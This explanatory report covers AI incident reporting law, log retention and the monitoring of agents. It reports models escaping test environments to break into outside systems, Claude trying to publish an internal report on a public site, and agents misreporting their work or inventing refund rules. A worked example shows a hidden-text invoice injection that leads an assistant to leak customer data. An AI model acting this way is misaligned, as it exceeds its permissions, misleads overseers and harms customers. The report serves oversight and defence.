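Providers have a broader duty to monitor after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must monitor in proportion to the risks and "actively and systematically" collect performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The purpose is to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A company that sells a loan model to forty banks can't see whether borrowers repay unless the banks share their data, so its contracts should cover data sharing. A bank that already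 monitors its models under EU financial law can add the new elements to its existing plan.

### When a provider has to report harm

The Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

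The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the reporting procedure. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and the AI system. At the latest, the report is due within 15 days of the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach that harms people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

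Because these periods start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that looks less carefully will tend to have later deadlines. The duty to actively collect data counters that incentive, but providers will still learn of many incidents from people rather than software. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. For the loan model, the 15 days might start with a phone call, so staff who handle complaints need to recognise a serious incident when they hear about one.

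The provider must investigate after reporting an incident. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This need not prevent an emergency fix, but restoring an older version can destroy evidence, so the bank should first save a complete copy of the faulty version, including its settings and input data.

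Under Article 73, financial providers that already have equivalent reporting duties in other EU law will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. For a loan model, that mostly means unlawful discrimination.

The definition also leaves out most near misses. If staff discover a fault an hour before the loan model would have wrongly rejected 4,000 people, no one has been harmed and the bank has nothing to report. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also list an unresolved question, whether repeated harm from one failure should count as one incident or many. If the 4,000 rejections did go out, one authority might record a single incident and another 4,000, and their statistics would not be comparable.

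The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, an indirect causal link between the AI system and the harm is sufficient for an incident to be reportable, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. A wrong medical analysis would be reportable even if it harmed the patient only through a doctor's later decision, and the same approach applies to a loan denial. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own *Serious incident guideline*, based on a June 2024 version of the Act.

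### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments that postponed most of them took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan model, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded as safety components in regulated products.

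Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, already apply on paper. They are in Chapter IX, which falls under the general application date of 2 August 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26.

Both articles probably have no practical effect yet. They concern only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are in the postponed sections. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. On the more plausible reading, the first monitoring plans and incident reports become compulsory on 2 December 2027, though a cautious provider could start earlier.

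The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amended Article 72 instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. A provider that waits for the template will have three months to write its plan.

The Act applies to systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank launches its loan model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk duties might never apply to it. It could be hard to decide whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

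Providers may also have trouble finding out where to send a report. Data Protection Report wrote in July 2026 that most member states were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities by the August deadline.

### General-purpose models, US states and data breaches

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which were not postponed. Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It sets no number of days, but signatories to a voluntary Code of Practice promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these commitments cover a model's whole lifecycle, not only the period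 after deployment.

California, New York and Illinois also regulate developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the three states use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

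The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover a bank that rents its model, though these state laws and the duties on general-purpose models normally would not. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An organisation must notify the data-protection authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It must document every breach, including those it need not report.

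| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Provider | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
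| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| GDPR | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data breach | 72 hours |

Suppose the assistant shows a customer's balance to a stranger, and staff find out at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The 72 hours end at 5 p.m. on Monday, so the bank needs someone who can assess the breach over the weekend. The AI Act would not require a serious incident report, because the assistant is not a high-risk system. If the loan model's software exposed applicants' files and also discriminated against some of them, the bank could owe two authorities separate reports with different deadlines.

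The duties also differ in how much information an authority receives. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. They want regulators to be able to ask for details, such as how the company detected the incident and how long detection took.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of incident reporting so far involved an internal test rather than a deployed product. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

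Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. There are two main arguments against a duty to report. First, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, while OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. Second, the Act exempts research activities.

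The threshold for a "serious" incident is unclear too. The Commission published a template for reports about general-purpose models in November 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* says the criteria for seriousness remain partly unspecified. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle whether the incident met the legal threshold, since a company can report out of caution.

The duty to report looks even weaker under US state law, where Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably did not qualify. It caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, which rules out the first three categories. It may meet part of the fourth, because the models may have deceived their developer and the test was not designed to elicit their behavior. The hardest part to show would be that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point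 out that an authority may need a report to determine whether the risk was higher, but the law requires a report only if the incident has already demonstrated that it was.

Euractiv wrote in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had made the incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Accounts conflict about another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv said the company had not reported it, while The Next Web, citing the Commission, said it had. Outside researchers found that incident too, and a reporting duty is of little use if a company's own monitoring misses the incident.

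Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report from October that the Commission's AI Office has since sent formal requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. (A model from Anthropic had also broken into three outside organisations during testing.) Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarises press reports from November that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

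These questions cover much more than the summary a US state would receive. They also show that the first reports left out basic facts, including the number of incidents. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the EU should build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare.

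On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, developers will have to monitor and report on test environments as well as products in use.

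### The duty to keep and the duty to delete

The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some logs, but the GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can often demand erasure. Sidhu and colleagues add that replacing names with codes may not protect people enough, because others can sometimes work out who they are. The exposed DeepSeek database shows the risk of keeping old conversations in an unprotected log.

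Deleting a record would also break the chain of linked hashes, so the bank keeps the conversation in a separate store and puts only its hash in the audit record. The bank can then delete the text on its deletion date and leave the chain intact.

A plain hash would not be safe enough, however. If the text were just an eight-digit account number, a computer could hash all 100 million possibilities in a couple of minutes and find the match. The bank should add a long random string to each text before hashing it, and delete that string together with the text. The remaining fields could still identify someone when combined, so they need their own deletion date.

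A court can override any of these dates. In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and argued that people who had used it to get round paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

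OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order suspended this for most individual users and for many businesses that used its models through the programming interface. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but the data already saved under the order remained.

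In a separate ruling that November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Users who asked ChatGPT about a debt or an illness in 2024 probably didn't expect a newspaper's lawyers to have a copy of the conversation two years later.

The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims or to meet a duty under EU or national law. A US court order does not automatically create such a duty, so a company that operates in both the EU and the US can face demands it can't fully reconcile.

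The bank can prepare by adding a "legal hold" field to its audit record, listing the case, the data covered and the date of the next review. Staff move the affected texts to a store that only the legal team can open, and deletion continues as normal for all other texts. This helps only if the court accepts a narrow hold, but the order against OpenAI covered far more conversations than those of suspected infringers.

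Data is safer if the operator never stores it. The order didn't cover business customers whose agreements with OpenAI provided for no retention, because there were no logs to preserve. But a bank with the same arrangement and no records of its own would have no log to consult if a customer disputed what the assistant had told them about a fee.

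## AI agents, from 2025

The imaginary bank's assistant became an agent when the bank let it issue refunds, and it can now do harm before anyone reads its output. A customer can check a wrong answer about fees before acting on it, but a wrong refund moves money before anyone can check it. If a fault made the assistant pay every refund twice, staff who reviewed the day's work the next morning would find 1,000 duplicate payments.

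The final answer also reveals less about what went wrong. Naveed and colleagues note that it can hide loops, unnecessary tool calls, half-finished tasks and correct results reached through an unsafe action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such unsafe action inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Without that check, Claude could truthfully have ended with the message "report shared", which would not have shown that the report was public.

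### One refund, step by step

On 14 October a customer asks for a refund of a £35 overdraft fee. The audit record preserves the decision and the evidence for it, while the trace links all the steps.

| Time | Step | What happens | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41:58 | Request | The customer asks for the refund | Trace number, customer, versions of the model and system prompt |
| 10:42:00 | Retrieval | The assistant fetches the fee schedule and refund policy | Search terms, document versions, passages returned |
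| 10:42:03 | Eligibility check | A program finds the fee on the account and no earlier refund this year | Version of the rule, account data used, outcome |
| 10:42:07 | Tool call | The assistant asks the refund tool to pay £35, and the tool waits for approval | Tool name, amount, account, permission used, the tool's reply |
| 10:47:30 | Approval | Employee 1182 approves | Who decided, when, what was on the screen, any change to the amount |
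| 10:47:32 | Result | The payment system credits the account, and a second query confirms it | Payment reference, the new account entry, total time and cost |

Engineers call each timed step a span. A sample log in *Agent System Operations* (2026) splits a refund into similar steps: a policy check, a call to the refund tool and a verification.

The refund took five and a half minutes, but the assistant needed only nine seconds before the wait for approval began. An operator who saw only the total might try to speed up the wrong part.

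If the assistant had skipped the eligibility check, this customer would have received the same refund and the same polite reply. Only the missing row would show the error, which could later lead the assistant to refund someone who was not eligible.

The second query at the end matters because a success code from a service is not evidence of a correct result, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out. The refund tool might return one after only queuing the payment. The paper also describes failures that appear long after their cause, such as an error at step 18 that results from an outdated memory the agent read at step 3. An engineer who looks only at step 18 will probably fix the wrong thing.

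*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that tools for collecting traces record what an agent did but do not influence it while it runs. To prevent harm, the bank therefore also needs limits inside the refund tool. The tool can refuse any unapproved payment above £25 and any second payment with the same request number, which prevents a double refund when the assistant retries after a slow reply.

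### Successful tasks with broken rules

Agents often complete a task while breaking the rules for it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In the benchmark they used, success depends mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. They added six checks, including whether the agent's actions followed company policy, whether it described the policy correctly, and whether it had done what it claimed. An attempt that failed any of these checks no longer counted as a success.

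Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed, depending on the model and the type of task. The table shows the results for the shop. The last two columns show the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the success rates, which is roughly the number of tokens used per finished task.

| Model | Successful attempts | Successful with no violation | Tokens per success | Tokens per success with no violation |
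|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 110,000 | 260,000 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 130,000 | 560,000 |

Mistral's model had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi, but a clearly lower one when violations were counted. Results were even worse for consistency across repeated attempts. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation in any of them.

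Many of the violations were false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule about refunds, rather than forbidden actions. A bank might treat these less severely than an unauthorised payment. A judge model, GPT-5, did most of the checking, including of its own work. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had marked as violations and agreed with 94 to 95% of them. This measures the judge's precision, but any violations it missed would make the true share higher. All three models now have successors, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

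GPT-5 repeatedly wrote that it would carry out an action the customer had already confirmed, but never made the tool call. The bank can easily catch this with ordinary code that looks for replies containing "I have refunded you" in traces with no payment reference.

Other rules need more interpretation. AgentPex extracts rules from an agent's own instructions and has judge models compare each trace with them. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) tested it on 424 customer-service traces. In one trace, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and got a perfect score from the benchmark, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100.

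The deductions show why a bank should rank its rules by how serious a breach would be. Four were for style, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and four were for writing to her and calling a tool in the same message. The most useful finding was that the agent never checked whether the cancellations had gone through, but the requirement to check came from a plan AgentPex had predicted for the task. If all of these raised the same alert, staff would soon ignore it.

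### What to track

| Signal | How the bank can measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Share of refunds reported as paid that the payment system confirms | The customer may not have been entitled to the refund |
| Invalid or repeated tool calls | Calls that a tool rejects; identical calls within one trace | Some repeats are sensible, such as checking again whether a payment has cleared |
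| Actions outside permission | Calls that access controls refuse; completed calls that no rule allows | Zero refusals may mean that the permissions are too broad |
| Changes to memory | Entries added, altered or deleted, with the source and age of each | An old entry can be right and a new one false |
| Messages between agents | Which agent asked another for what, under one trace number | Each message can look harmless alone |
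| Human approvals and overrides | Share of proposals that staff reject or change; time spent on each | Few rejections can mean good proposals or inattentive staff |
| Cost per finished task | Model, tool and staff costs, including failed attempts, divided by confirmed tasks | Skipping a check makes a task cheaper |

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that experts regularly read a sample of traces and that operators attach the matching trace to every user complaint. It also recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. Claude Code uses a similar, simple threshold in its "auto mode", where a classifier checks tool calls in place of the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

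Some agents also write out their reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal.

### How much human approval is worth

Human approval is a common safeguard for risky actions, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its whole plans.

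A high approval rate could mean that most requests are safe, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%.

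The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, though the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. It is less convincing evidence of auto mode's safety. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that the agent was not authorised to take. Such actions can be much harder to recognise than a plainly dangerous command.

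Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in users and tasks may explain part of the gap.

For the bank, the approval rate alone is a nearly useless measure of employees' attention. If 10 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong, employees who catch all ten approve 99.0% of proposals. Employees who catch only about one, as Anthropic's testers did, approve 99.9%. The bank can measure attention better by planting some plainly wrong proposals in the queue, with the payment disabled, and counting how many of these the employees reject. It can also show employees the whole case, including the fee, the rule and the account history, since Claude Code's users examined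 plans more closely than single commands.

### The Australian addendum

The Australian Government's addendum on agents, from June 2026, has two criteria on monitoring. Under AGT.8.1, agencies must continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. The examples go well beyond a chatbot's questions and answers:

- whether agents drift from their goals, or come into conflict with one another
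- the order of their actions and the messages between them
- failed tool calls, and misuse or poisoning of tools
- memory that is duplicated, outdated, leaking or open to unauthorised access
- changes in what an agent has authority to do

The criterion is mandatory, but it lists these items only as things monitoring "may include". An agency that never looked at its agents' memory could therefore argue that it had complied.

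AGT.8.2 recommends but does not require a "control tower", a central layer where managers and technical staff can see which agents are running and their versions, costs and risks. The control tower may also recommend or automate responses to incidents. A control tower would help a bank whose departments each set up their own agents, because nobody can monitor an agent they do not know about. However, a central layer that can change every agent is an attractive target for attackers, so the bank would have to restrict access to it.

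Neither criterion gives a numerical threshold. The Australian Government describes the addendum as best practice guidance and expects agencies to apply it together with the main AI standard.

### Shared trace formats

Traces are easier to compare when all software uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for traces of ordinary software, and its contributors are extending it to generative AI. Under the new conventions, each agent run, model call and tool call produces a span, and token use and duration are recorded as metrics. The bank could then send traces from two suppliers' agents to one monitoring tool.

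The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives agent spans the status "development". Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new span for retrieval and new rules for naming tool calls. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

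Such changes can silently disable a monitor. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier. After an update, an alert that searches for the old name will find nothing, and the dashboard will look as if there were no problems. The bank should record which version each agent uses and test every alert after an update by deliberately triggering it.

Traces can be incomplete even when they share a format. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how fresh a memory was or where reasoning came from. Traces can also break when one agent hands work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining several logs. Attaching the same trace ID to each message would make this much simpler.

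### Agent identifiers

Each agent needs its own account on the bank's systems, so that a log entry identifies both the agent and the employee or customer it was working for. If five agents share one account, an investigator can't tell which of them changed a record.

Websites also need to identify the agents that visit them. A browser normally sends a short text naming itself, but any program can copy that text. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. This confirms which service sent the request, but not that a customer wanted the action.

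At the end of 2025, few AI agents reliably identified themselves to websites. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Seven published a stable name and the network addresses they use, six identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. If one of those six logs in to the bank's website, the security team may be unable to tell a customer's agent from the customer or a thief.

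### What developers and deployers have published

The same index found that ten of the 30 agents gave customers detailed traces of their actions, and six gave only summaries of their reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had no documented way. Some agents may have features that their developers have not publicly documented.

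Companies that use agents mostly keep them under close human supervision. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use between April and November 2025. Of those who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In a smaller group of 31, 74% relied on people to check results and 52% used judge models, often together. At two of the companies interviewed, experts review the answers in which the judge model has low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so careful teams may be overrepresented.

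Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. Claude classified the calls and found signs of human involvement in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, since checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are probably hardest to spot, than in the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

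New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although harder tasks could also explain the interruptions. An operator that counted only approvals would see a drop in oversight and miss the increase in interruptions.

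Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session when customers build their own agents. A bank that builds an assistant on Anthropic's model therefore can't expect Anthropic to notice that the assistant has paid the same refund twice.

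## How the four domains interact

In November, a customer uploads an invoice to the bank's assistant and asks whether it is genuine. The assistant can now send emails as well as issue refunds. The invoice contains an instruction, in white text, to email the customer's details to an outside address. The assistant sends her name, address and balance, then replies vaguely about invoices in general. She asks again, gets another vague reply and leaves.

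Staff in each of the four domains have part of the evidence.

| Domain | What staff see | What they may conclude | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | An email unrelated to the question, then a failed task | The assistant picks the wrong tool for invoices | Data has left the bank |
| Safety | Two days later, a complaint about a caller who knew the customer's exact balance | An ordinary phone scam | The balance came from the assistant |
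| Security | Hidden text in a document and an email to an unknown address | One successful injection, dealt with by blocking the address | The customer needs a warning |
| Compliance | Nothing, until another team calls | A quiet week | A notification deadline is running |

Each conclusion is reasonable given the evidence that team has. An engineer who sees one failed task among thousands has little reason to suspect a thief, and staff who handle fraud complaints don't normally read invoices.

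The deadline is the easiest part to miss. The bank has 72 hours to notify a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, and it counts as aware once its security analyst is. If the analyst confirms the leak at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and compliance hears about it at noon on Friday, compliance has three hours left to notify.

### Identifiers that join the records

The teams can combine their evidence only if their records share identifiers.

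| Shared identifier | What the bank can find with it |
|---|---|
| Trace number | Every step of the request, from the upload to the email |
| Document hash | Other customers who uploaded the same file |
| Destination address | Other emails the assistant sent there |
| Customer reference | The later complaint, and the person to warn |
| Model and prompt version | Whether the problem began with a recent release |
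| Incident number | The notes and decisions of all four teams |

Suppose a search for the invoice's hash finds four other customers. An attacker can defeat that search by changing one character in each copy, so the bank also searches for the destination address and finds two more. The complaint is harder to connect because a customer on the phone doesn't know her trace number, so staff have to search by customer reference and look through her recent conversations.

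Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. They also cite a warning that communication delays make it impossible to record many agents' states at the same instant. Timestamps therefore don't reliably show the order of events. If the email service's clock runs 40 seconds slow, the email may appear to come before the upload. The bank can avoid this error by having each step record the step that triggered it.

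Joined records also reveal more than separate ones. Rao and colleagues cite research on agent identifiers which found that an identifier that is harmless alone can expose a user when combined with the times and details in an incident report. The bank can let all four teams work with trace numbers and keep the list linking those numbers to customers' names in a separate store that only the lead investigator can open.

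### One signal with several explanations

Some signals belong to more than one domain. If the share of conversations with an uploaded document jumps from 2% to 6% overnight, a data scientist would call it input drift, while a security analyst might suspect an attack. A few checks can help distinguish ordinary drift from an attack.

| Check | Points to drift | Points to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who is uploading | Customers with long and varied histories | Many new or long-dormant accounts |
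| How similar the files are | Many senders and layouts | Near-copies of one file |
| What else changed | The bank has just asked customers to upload statements | Nothing at the bank or in the news |
| What happens next | Ordinary questions and answers | Failed tool calls, or emails nobody requested |

None of these is conclusive. A debt collector that sends the same letter to thousands of people will also produce near-copies, and an attacker can hide among genuine uploads.

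If the bank mistakes an attack for drift and retrains its detector on the new documents as normal examples, the detector may learn to ignore injections. If it mistakes drift for an attack and blocks uploads, it turns away 6,000 conversations a day. It therefore makes sense for one person to run all the checks before either team responds.

Cost is another signal the domains share. A jump in tokens per conversation can come from an agent stuck in a loop, a wordier model version, or an outsider sending long requests to copy the model.

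A shift in inputs can also turn a performance problem into a safety problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, when the mix of patients and symptoms changed abruptly. The model was temporarily shut down as a result, which spared staff the extra alerts but also removed any correct warnings it would have given.

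### Repairs that do damage elsewhere

After the leak, the bank's security team might make its filters stricter. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and the same increase at the bank would add 380 refusals a day. Some customers would probably be affected more than others, since Google DeepMind's detectors raised far more false alarms on harmless questions about security than on ordinary requests. Customers asking whether an invoice is a scam would be the most likely to be refused.

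A stricter filter might even improve the performance figures. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 answers are unsupported by the bank's documents, and the filter blocks 2,000 answers, 500 of them unsupported. The bank now scores the remaining 98,000 answers and finds 3,500 unsupported, so the rate drops from 4.0% to 3.6%. But the filter has also blocked 1,500 good answers, which the bank will notice only if it tracks over-refusal.

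Davis and colleagues measured how correcting models for drift affected their fairness. They used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then ran two versions of each model on the next ten years of records, leaving one unchanged and adjusting the other's predicted probabilities whenever a drift detector showed that calibration had worsened. As is common practice, the detector measured calibration only across all patients combined.

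| Model | Adjustments | Overall result | Gap in accuracy between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Accuracy and calibration restored, recall below its starting level | Returned to about its original size |
| Death | 2 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored | Grew, but less than without adjustments |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored | Grew, with no clear effect from the adjustments |

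The repair made the readmission model more accurate but lowered its recall. Recall had been rising in the unadjusted version, but in the repaired version it ended up below its initial 69%. This is probably because readmissions had become rarer, so the adjustments lowered the predicted risks and left fewer patients above the alert threshold. A hospital using such a model to decide whom to follow up would have missed more of the patients who came back.

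Without adjustments, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed. The adjustments improved calibration more for men, who accounted for ten times as many operations, and in later years the adjusted model had the larger gap. An analyst who tracked only the gap would have preferred the unadjusted model, even though its calibration had deteriorated. Reports therefore need to show the figures for each group next to any measure of fairness.

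Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they tested the models on old records rather than in live use. Still, the study is good evidence that repairing a model's overall performance can help a particular group, harm it or leave it unaffected, and that the operator has to measure the effect.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a similar failure, because a change that did well on user ratings made the model less safe. The bank can reduce the risk by running the tests from all four domains on every fix. After an emergency fix, it can run the quickest tests first and the rest the next day.

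### Evidence that becomes a liability

Full conversation logs are useful in every domain. Graders need them to judge answers, safety staff to understand complaints, investigators to find the text an attacker planted, and compliance staff to settle disputes. But logs can leak, as DeepSeek's exposed database showed, and the operator may have legal duties both to keep and to delete them.

The bank could keep the text of all conversations for 30 days instead of six months, and after that keep only the flagged ones and a random 200 from each day. With 1,089 flags a day, the long-term store would hold about 1.3% of conversations. If the injection detector had missed the invoice, the text would probably be gone when a complaint arrived in the sixth week, but the audit record, which is kept longer, would still contain the tool call and the destination address.

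An investigation file that explains precisely how the invoice got past the filters helps engineers and regulators, but it would also help the next attacker and the customer's lawyer. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said organisations have few incentives to report incidents and some reason to withhold information that reflects badly on them. The bank can counter this by deciding in advance what every file must contain, so that nobody chooses under pressure what to leave out.

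### Reading 1,089 alerts a day

All four domains compete for people's time. Sidhu and colleagues write that high alert volumes heavily burden the staff who have to check them, and that balancing sensitivity against workload may get harder as systems grow.

Reading the 1,089 daily alerts from the base-rate example, of which 90 are real, takes about 54 hours at three minutes each. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the bank needs nine reviewers every day of the week, or about 13 employees before allowing for holidays.

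The table compares that with three cheaper options. The higher threshold is assumed to reduce recall from 90% to 60% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2%. The second check is assumed to be a slower classifier that passes on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones.

| Option | Alerts read | Hours a day | Harmful conversations found | Missed, out of 100 | Minutes per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
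| Read every alert | 1,089 | 54 | 90 | 10 | 36 |
| Read a random fifth | 218 | 11 | 18 | 82 | 36 |
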